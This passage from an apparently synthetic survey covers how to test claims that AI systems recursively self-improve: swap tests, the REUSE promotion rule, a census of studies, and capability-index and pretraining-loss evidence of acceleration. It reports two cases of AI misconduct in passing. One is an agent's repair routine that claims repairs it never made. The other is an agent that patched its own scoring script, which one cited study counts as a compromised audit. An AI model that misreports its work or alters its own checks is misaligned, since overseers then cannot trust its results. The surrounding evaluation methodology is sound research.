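| Transferred from earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

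The improver accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is good evidence of enabling value, because the version with only a transferred improver started with the same task agent and number of attempts as the version with nothing transferred.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so an improver could gain a lot just by fixing the format. The advantage also nearly vanished in a longer test that let the improvers keep changing themselves for 200 rounds. Hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience may therefore have provided a head start without raising the level the system could eventually reach.

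### Lineages that simply got more trials

An ancestor with many descendants has more chances to produce a good one. Suppose every new agent's score is a random draw with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, whoever its parent is. The best of two descendants will average 42.8, and the best of twenty 49.3. Crediting ancestors for their best descendants would then reward whichever ancestor happened to get the most descendants in the search. The scores are also noisy. If twenty agents can each pass half of all tasks, there is a 68% chance that at least one will pass eight or more of its first ten.

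This objection applies to the definition of metaproductivity, which uses the best descendant and so depends on how many descendants the search will create. It also applies to the correlations, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives promising clades more descendants, which raises their best scores and can make its predictions look more accurate.

The estimate that guides the search is less vulnerable because it is an average. Under the same assumptions, twenty descendants would have the same expected average as two. But the search tests strong agents more often, so extra testing can still raise the estimate. Suppose one agent in a clade passes 30% of tasks and another passes 70%. With ten tests each, the expected estimate is 50%. If the search gives the stronger agent 30 more tests, the expected estimate rises to 62%, although neither agent has changed.

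Averages also undervalue ancestors that produce mostly weak descendants but occasionally an excellent one. If nine descendants pass 20% of tasks and one passes 90%, their average is 27%. A clade whose members all pass 40% would score higher, although the search needs only one excellent agent at the end.

Reading the code does not settle which changes deserve credit either. Wang and colleagues highlight an agent that modifies itself in several ways in one step. The code they print from it includes an error-repair routine that only logs what it would do, such as installing a missing module, and then reports that it attempted a repair. Such a routine could remain in a successful lineage without contributing to its success.

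A more direct answer is to give each ancestor the same number of new trials, as improvement@k does. Zhang and colleagues chose which agents to transfer by how well the agents' descendants had done, so some of those agents could have been lucky. But luck in the earlier runs would not explain success in 50 new attempts at a different task. Agents selected in the same way from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had an improvement@50 of zero, although they also had to work with that system's fixed instructions.

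The selection rule reduced the credit for gains that took many generations to appear, because such gains are harder to attribute to the original agent. If each generation reduced the credit by 10%, for example, a gain of 0.20 would count as 0.16 after two generations but only 0.07 after ten. This limits credit for coincidental gains, but it also favors agents whose benefits arrive early.

Equal trials require a lot of computation. Testing all 55 agents from a typical search with 50 attempts each, repeated five times, would mean creating up to 13,750 new agents. Researchers can use pooled results to choose a few promising ancestors, then run equal trials and the swap tests described in the next section only on those.

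## Showing that the improver itself has improved

In a self-improving system, the improver is the part that proposes changes. It can make the agent much better without itself improving, since ten useful edits from an unchanged improver will still raise the agent's score. Finding out whether the improver has improved takes a separate experiment, which few researchers have run.

### Five claims and their evidence

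*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems. Most of these claims require a test on held-out tasks, which are tasks not used to choose among candidates.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The product is better | final and initial systems compared on a held-out test | a higher score on the tasks that guided the search |
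| Gains accumulate | the same held-out test at successive rounds | a held-out test only at the end |
| Gains repeat | held-out results from two or more full reruns | repeated tests of one final system |
| The improver is better | old and new improvers compared from the same start with the same budget | a better product, or a longer list of accepted changes |
| Improver gains grow | a series of such comparisons, with total costs | development scores that rise faster and faster |

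A system can meet some of these standards without meeting others. A loop may reliably end with a better agent even if the score falls in some rounds. The gains per round may shrink even as the improver gets better, because the agent has fewer weaknesses left to fix. The first three claims can all be true even if the loop's improver never changes.

Testing on new tasks is also not enough if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play experiment in which the share of a model's answers that an AI judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

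ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, shows why the accumulation of gains needs its own test. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data used to guide the changes fell from about 40% to 21%. But its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, so almost all the improvement there came from the first two rounds.

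### How luck produces a rising score

Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of passing any task, and a benchmark has 100 tasks. Luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will average about 62.5%, or 2.5 standard deviations above the agents' true ability. A developer who picks the agent with that score will see a gain of about 12.5 points, though it is no better than the others. With 1,000 agents, the best score will average about 66%.

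A list of accepted changes can grow in the same way. Chen and colleagues consider a loop that tries 99 useless changes and accepts any that beats the best score so far. The first has a 1/2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. This calculation assumes independent errors, but scores on a shared set of tasks are usually correlated.

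*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. It accepted two and four in two further runs, for an average of 4.3 per run. We can learn almost nothing from these counts about whether the accepted rewrites helped.

Much better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, beat the starting agent on all four, and matched or beat a research agent that the company Weco developed over two years. But an earlier version, AIDE₄₇, beat AIDE₈₅ on two of the four, so the gains did not accumulate steadily.

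AIDE₈₅ had also patched a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one case crashed. Srikanth and colleagues consider the patch a repair, while Chen and colleagues list it as a compromised audit. Either way, the outside benchmarks are more reliable here than the score that guided the run.

### Reusing the same test

When a loop uses the same test in every round, it runs a growing risk of a false promotion, which is an accepted change that does not help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports on loops of 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, or up to 1,600 comparisons per loop. If every candidate were useless and each comparison had a 5% error rate, about 80 of the 1,600 would pass.

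The problem gets worse when the improver learns from the scores. Suppose 100 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. The best will get about 54% right. Someone who knows all the scores can reverse the answers of every program that scored below half and then take a majority vote. The vote will get about 60% of these questions right, but only about 50% of new ones. With 1,000 programs, it will get about 79% of the original questions right and do no better on new ones. Ordinary corrections for the number of tests do not cover this case, because they assume that nobody used earlier results from the same test to design the candidates.

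Sun and colleagues propose a promotion rule called REUSE, which limits what the improver can learn:

1. It compares each candidate with the current system on the same tasks and counts only the tasks that exactly one of them passes.
2. It promotes a candidate only if the candidate wins so many of these tasks that luck is a very unlikely explanation. If several qualify, it takes the one with the largest gain.
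3. It returns only this decision to the improver and keeps all scores hidden.

Later candidates can then depend on the test only through the list of past decisions. If p promotions have occurred before round t, with K candidates per round, the number of possible lists is C(t−1, p) · K^p, where C counts the ways to choose which p rounds had promotions. REUSE divides its total error allowance α among all the comparisons that could follow from any of these lists. Each comparison gets

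δ = α / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)]

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. It requires a test set independent of everything used to develop the candidates.

With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.0016 in round 1 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three promotions. The smallest improvement the rule can reliably detect is about √(2d · ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of test tasks and d is the share of those tasks on which the two systems differ. With 10,000 tasks and d at 10%, this threshold rises from 1.2 percentage points in round 1 to 2.7 in round 100, so REUSE is likely to reject small gains in late rounds. It will also reject a change that only makes later changes better, because that change has no immediate gain.

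In the experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest. Sun and colleagues measured the true effect of each promotion on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives results from 30 runs with a reused test of 2,000 examples.

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | Final true gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best candidate if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
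| Elite, a population-based search | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Correct only for the number of tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Elite made 89 false promotions, which were 20.7% of its promotions and the highest share of any rule, while REUSE made none. The simplest rule still made 71 false promotions with a larger test of 10,000 examples. REUSE made only about 96 promotions with the smaller test, so its true error rate there could still be around 3%.

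The simplest rule ended with the same true gain as REUSE, so the false promotions did little harm to the final product, but they made the record of progress unreliable. REUSE also gained far more than the rule that corrects only for the number of tests, probably because it uses most of its error allowance in early rounds, when large gains are easier to find. These results come from a single classification task, and coding agents may behave differently.

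### The swap test

We can't tell from even a perfectly reliable list of improvements whether the improver got better, because the improver and the agent change together. For example, if the old improver adds 8 points to the original agent, and the new improver later adds 3 points to the improved agent, those gains alone don't show which improver is better.

| | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
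| Original agent | +8 | not tested |
| Improved agent | not tested | +3 |

Suppose the old improver adds 8 points to the original agent, and the new improver then adds 3 to the improved agent. The new improver looks worse, but we haven't measured how much it would have added to the original agent, or how much the old one would have added to the improved agent. If those values are 12 and 1, the new improver is better from both starting points. If they are 8 and 3, the two improvers are equally good. More runs of the same loop would measure the two known values more precisely but would not provide the missing ones. Chen and colleagues prove this for loops in which the agent's state determines which improver works on it.

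A swap test fills in a missing value. Researchers make copies of one starting system, give some to the old improver and some to the new one with the same budget, and compare the products on a held-out test. If g(s, I) is the average held-out gain when improver I works on system s, the new improver is better at s when

g(s, new) > g(s, old)

The old and new improvers must start from identical systems, because systems with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve. Suppose two agents both score zero, one because it lacks the necessary skills and the other because it writes its answers in the wrong format. Any improver could add 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's. If the old improver worked on the first agent and the new one worked on the second, the new one would appear better by 0.7 even if they were equally good.

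Many researchers compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver is frozen. This measures the value of letting the improver change over a whole run. But the two loops soon work on different agents, so the comparison does not show that the later improver would beat the earlier one if both started from the same agent.

Researchers need a series of swap tests to show that an improver is getting better by larger amounts each round. If the improvers from four successive rounds add 5, 6, 8 and 11 points to the same starting agent, the increases from one improver to the next are 1, 2 and 3 points. Gains of 5, 8, 10 and 11 points would also show a better improver each round, but the increases would shrink from 3 points to 2 to 1.

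A swap test can also end too early. If one improver uses its first ten changes to build tools for later work, and another fixes easy faults and then stalls, the second would win a ten-change test even if the first would be far ahead after fifty changes.

### A census of 90 studies

To find out how often researchers provide this evidence, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of the 173 they found, 114 described and tested a working improvement loop, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving. The table covers these 90.

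| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some test beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Tests across rounds, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Two or more full reruns with such tests | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Comparison with a baseline at equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Swap test at equal budget, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

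Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 include a related comparison, and the new method does better in 22 of them. But seven compare a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine make other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator. Another three start from identical systems but don't state that the budgets were equal.

Some of the counts are uncertain. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a human independently coded 30 randomly chosen studies. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.87 for reruns but only 0.36 for tests on unused tasks, 0.25 for equal-budget baselines and 0.12 for whether a study's claims went beyond its tests. A third reader settled 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174.

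The corrected sample includes 22 of the 90 studies. Of these 22, 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% tested two or more reruns, compared with 60% and 22% in the full census. The census figures are therefore probably too high, although the sample is small.

The count of swap tests is more reliable, because a second person coded all the improver comparisons without seeing the earlier codes. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, with a kappa of 0.74. Chen and colleagues then applied a strict rule that both arms must start from identical material. They excluded *Hyperagents* because its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the improver. However, the improver-only transfer described in the previous section kept the task agent the same, so one could reasonably count that experiment.

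### Swap tests that found a gain

An early example is *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). STOP starts with a short program, the seed improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a solution and keeps the best one. The program then improves its own code in the same way. One later version kept a group of good solutions and usually built on the best of them, but occasionally on another.

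The STOP researchers took an improver produced after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks, without further tuning. It beat the seed improver on all five. Results on two of them were:

| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

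The researchers had picked an improver that did well on the original task, so its score there may have been partly luck. They did not use the new tasks to choose it, which makes the transfer result more convincing. But the gain varied greatly between tasks and also depended on the language model. According to Chen and colleagues, self-improvement helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. A weaker model may be unable to write or use a more elaborate search program. A swap test with one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same improver would perform with another.

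Another of the four studies, MetaRSI, gave the original and updated improvers separate copies of the same released system and equal budgets. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In the drawing system Sivia, the learned improver also did better than the initial one from the same starting point.

The fourth, MASS, is less convincing because the same model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Its gains were in scores given by AI judges, while its scores on two benchmarks that check answers by running code fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

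### A null result from AIDE²

AIDE² rewrote its research agent many times, but Weco's human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test to see whether a discovered agent, AIDE₄₇, would be a better improver. Both arms started from AIDE₄₇, with AIDE₄₇ itself as the improver in one arm and the human-designed agent in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

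The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-designed agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and the small number of runs supports this. If final scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.008, four times the observed gap. A true advantage of 0.01 for either improver would then fit the data. For comparison, the accepted rewrites in the original eight-day run together raised the score by 0.075.

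A longer test would not necessarily have favored AIDE₄₇. Its average reached the final range after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed agent. If this difference is real, a 20-step test would have shown an advantage for AIDE₄₇ that was gone by step 50. AIDE₄₇ may have been a faster improver without being able to reach a better final result.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates that distinction. A program-repair search that learned from failed attempts needed about 10 checks per problem on average, while a blind search needed 1,094. Both could solve exactly the same 2,187 problems. The first search would therefore look far better on a tight budget, but the two would tie if checks were unlimited.

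Both arms also ended close to the 0.778 that the original run had reached, which may be near the limit of what rewrites could achieve with that language model and budget. Starting both improvers from the weaker original agent would leave more room for a difference to appear. Each arm kept the same improver for all 50 steps, so the test could not measure any benefit from upgrading the improver repeatedly.

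The result therefore does not rule out that the improver got better, but it also gives no reason to expect a delayed gain. More runs would reduce the noise, and longer runs would test for a late benefit. Both would take a lot of time, since 50 steps take about four days at the pace of the original run. Srikanth and colleagues say that a firm answer would also require testing each final agent on outside benchmarks. Anyone repeating the test should decide beforehand whether to compare speed or final score, because the two could give different winners.

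### What SelfImprove-Bench measures

These comparisons are also limited because a product may do well only on tasks similar to those used to improve it. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six computer games to test how far gains carry over. It compares three methods: ACE, which edits a collection of notes; AHE, which revises an agent's prompt, tools and surrounding code; and HyperAgents, which can also edit its own improver. Each method improved an agent on one game at a time, giving 18 combinations of method and game.

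| Test after improvement | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| Replays of earlier game instances | 10 of 18 |
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances | 14 of 18 |
| Another game requiring the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game requiring a different ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

Most gains carried over to new instances, but only half of the combinations improved on a related game. Performance on replays fell in eight cases, so later changes sometimes made an agent worse at what it could already do. Two of the games had only five fixed evaluation tasks each, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

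Rankings also changed with difficulty. On a farming game, the HyperAgents agent beat the AHE agent at the training difficulty, by 1.179 to 1.080, but lost on harder instances, by 0.942 to 1.069. HyperAgents still produced more improvement on the harder instances, where its agent had risen from 0.857 while AHE's had fallen slightly from 1.073. Comparing only the final scores would credit AHE with an advantage that its agent had from the start.

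These tests measure the product, and would be useful for scoring the two arms of a swap test. But the main experiments produced no new improver to swap in. Xu and colleagues classified the 915 changes that the three methods kept and found that none altered an improver, although HyperAgents allows such changes.

In a separate experiment that explicitly allowed changes to the improver, between 20% and 45% of the retained changes were to the improver. On a combat game, an agent scored 1.326 with a changing improver and 1.207 with a fixed one, up from 0.751 before either run. This result favors letting the improver change, but it comes from one game, and the two improvers were working from different agents after the opening steps.

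## Measuring acceleration from finished models

A swap test needs both the old improver and the new one, but the largest AI developers keep their training procedures secret. Outsiders can still study the finished models. If new models start to beat their predecessors by more than the earlier trend predicts, something in their development has probably sped up. The main evidence comes from scores that combine many benchmarks and from the losses models reach in pretraining. In 2026 both pointed to faster progress, but they implied different start dates and sizes for the speedup.

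### How a capability index works

A single benchmark rarely covers several years of progress, because early models fail almost every question on a hard benchmark and later models correctly answer almost every question on an easy one. A capability index avoids this problem by fitting a single ability score to each model's results on many benchmarks of differing difficulty.

The usual method is item response theory, which also underlies many school and university exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses it to build an index of mathematical ability. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

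σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability (not its weights, as in earlier sections), bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A program fits these values together so that the predicted chances match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

The table shows the scores this formula gives on two hypothetical benchmarks, with a set to 1 and difficulties of 0 and 4.

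| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by 2 at each step, but someone with only the easy benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped, and someone with only the hard one that it had sped up.

A model does not need results on every benchmark, provided that enough models have results on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link them. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, Anthropic's internal version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's.

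The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI scales its math index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The step from 130 to 140 may not be as difficult or as useful as the step from 140 to 150, and a trend that is straight on this scale could be curved on another. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points per year on one scale.

### Fitting a change of slope

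To look for acceleration, analysts plot scores against release dates and fit two straight lines that meet at a break. With t for time and τ for the date of the break:

score = s + bt, before τ

score = s + bτ + b′(t − τ), after τ

The acceleration is the ratio b′/b. The fitting program can also choose τ. Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so the analyst has to penalize the extra parameters or check the fit on later data.

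A fit of this kind can mistake a jump for a change of slope. Suppose an index has risen by 15 points a year for a long time. One unusually large model then adds 6 points, after which progress continues at the old 15 points a year. If a new model comes out every quarter and the break falls one quarter before the jump, the fit gives these results:

| Models since the break | Fitted slope, points per year | Apparent acceleration |
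|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 23 | 1.5 times |
| 8 | 19 | 1.3 times |

The slope never changed, but after a year the fit still shows progress 1.5 times as fast. Fitting lines that do not have to meet would reveal the jump, although with only a few models it is hard to tell a jump from a change in slope.

For each of four measures of ability, Epoch AI fitted eight trend shapes to the early data, including a single line, two lines and several curves that bend upward. It then scored how well each shape predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's general index, the math index, and METR's time horizon (how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time).

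The best fit for these three used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several of the upward curves predicted later scores about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for such conditions, or the one year of data from before reasoning models may be too little to reveal a break. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so progress in other fields may not have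 sped up as much.

Even the date when progress sped up is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its general index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models give an incomplete picture because companies also have stronger unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that lists data on pretraining, reinforcement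 learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny gives these estimates:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
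|---|---|
| Main fit to AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis. When the analysis itself changes, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

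METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On the easy benchmark in the first table, raising a model's ability from 4 to 5 raises its score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about one question in a hundred. Small errors in the test can therefore change the index considerably.

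Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. They also make it harder to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped with its Mythos models and otherwise continued at the old rate, an argument that Mowshowitz says the public models alone would allow. But part of the acceleration could still be a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refitted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data well.

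### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

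In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets the report to mean that several causes may have started the acceleration, but that AI is probably the main reason progress has remained fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. She notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this conclusion.

The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing its redactions. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust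 METR's judgment on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

The commenter nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024. On the public index, the slope of OpenAI's trend about doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, one might expect the industry's best scores to rise at four times the original rate, and they do not. Each company appears to have sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year or more earlier.

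This account would also help explain METR's lower figure for all developers, because OpenAI's models were already improving quickly during the earlier period. It also weakens the argument from persistence, because OpenAI's faster trend continued after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to contribute much to research, so a high slope can last without help from AI. But the account does not rule out a large contribution from AI at Anthropic. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and compute that could distinguish the two explanations, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

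### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in AI. He proposes it as a measure that developers could share and use in safety standards.

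The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. At each token of a held-out text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model's score is the average over the text. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms and tokens, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

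METR fitted two lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios of roughly four to ten.

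The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope is small, and that slope summarizes the earlier period poorly. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then differed little. The trend would be better described as early progress, a long plateau and a rapid fall than as a slow trend followed by a fast one.

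Even if loss falls seven times as fast, training efficiency has also not necessarily improved seven times as fast. Suppose again that the reducible loss (the part above the floor) falls as C^(−0.05) with compute C. Under a fixed procedure, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute if the floor is zero, and about 1,000 times as much if the floor is 0.4. Converting OpenAI's curve into a compute-equivalent gain therefore requires knowing both the floor and the exponent.

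### Why the loss might have fallen so quickly

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress before 2026, making the plateau look flatter than it was.

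The held-out dataset is also small. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The text comes from a codebase, so training on more code could lower this loss faster than the loss on other text.

If the fall is real, it did not necessarily happen in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and trained a model known as Spud. Spud was released around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as bringing together two years of research. Larger runs followed as OpenAI used compute that it had not been able to exploit before. gw thinks this ordinary explanation should be the default, and that METR should have included it.

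The record of finished models would then show when OpenAI applied its improvements, not when it found them. Suppose researchers find one improvement every ten weeks for two years, and each lowers the loss by 0.01. The loss falls steadily if every new model adopts the latest improvement, but if all ten enter the same model, it stays flat for two years and then drops by 0.1. No test of a single candidate would reveal this form of delayed value, which can produce a sharp break without any acceleration in research.

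The capability indexes show no break when the loss does, which is a further puzzle. Techkoll summarizes an explanation that the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on December 5, 2026. Models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Better use of long outputs can raise benchmark scores while the pretraining loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models may have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

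Suppose better use of long outputs adds 12 index points in one year and better pretraining adds 3. If the two figures swap the next year, the index rises 15 points both times, but the loss could fall about four times as fast in the second year. If the hypothesis is right, the break should reappear in tests that limit models to very short answers. In the two main indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, models can use output tokens flexibly.

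### Kaplan's reply and what loss leaves out

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, with a reply by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Techkoll reports Kaplan's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning produced large gains on the capability index with almost no change in loss.

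Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but index scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 15 points a year, the 22-point gap would be about a year and a half of progress, none of which appears in the pretraining loss.

GPT-4.5 is the opposite case. It was a larger model that interrupted the long plateau, and Mowshowitz observes that its loss was similar to that of the later GPT-5.5. Ranking models by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 and about level with GPT-5.5, regardless of how much later training improved each one.

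Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to METR's reading in Techkoll, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so a faster fall stands out less. The companies used different datasets, so their curves are not directly comparable.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, index scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores for such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result was nearly the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. This suggests that about half of the recent progress in these models came from outside pretraining, though the share may differ at the leading companies.

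The two measures therefore respond to different changes:

| Change in development | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Better optimizer or data for pretraining | falls | usually rises |
| Larger pretraining run | falls | usually rises |
| More or better reinforcement learning | hardly changes | rises |
| Better use of long reasoning | hardly changes | rises if the test allows enough tokens |
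| Training aimed at the benchmarks | hardly changes | rises, with little gain elsewhere |
| Same model for half the compute | no change | no change |

The last row matters for monitoring learning procedures because a company that doubles the efficiency of its training can keep the saving instead of spending it on a better model. If it does, neither measure changes, even though the procedure has improved just as much. Tools that only make later research easier also don't affect either measure until a finished model benefits from them.

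### Separating procedures, compute and AI's contribution

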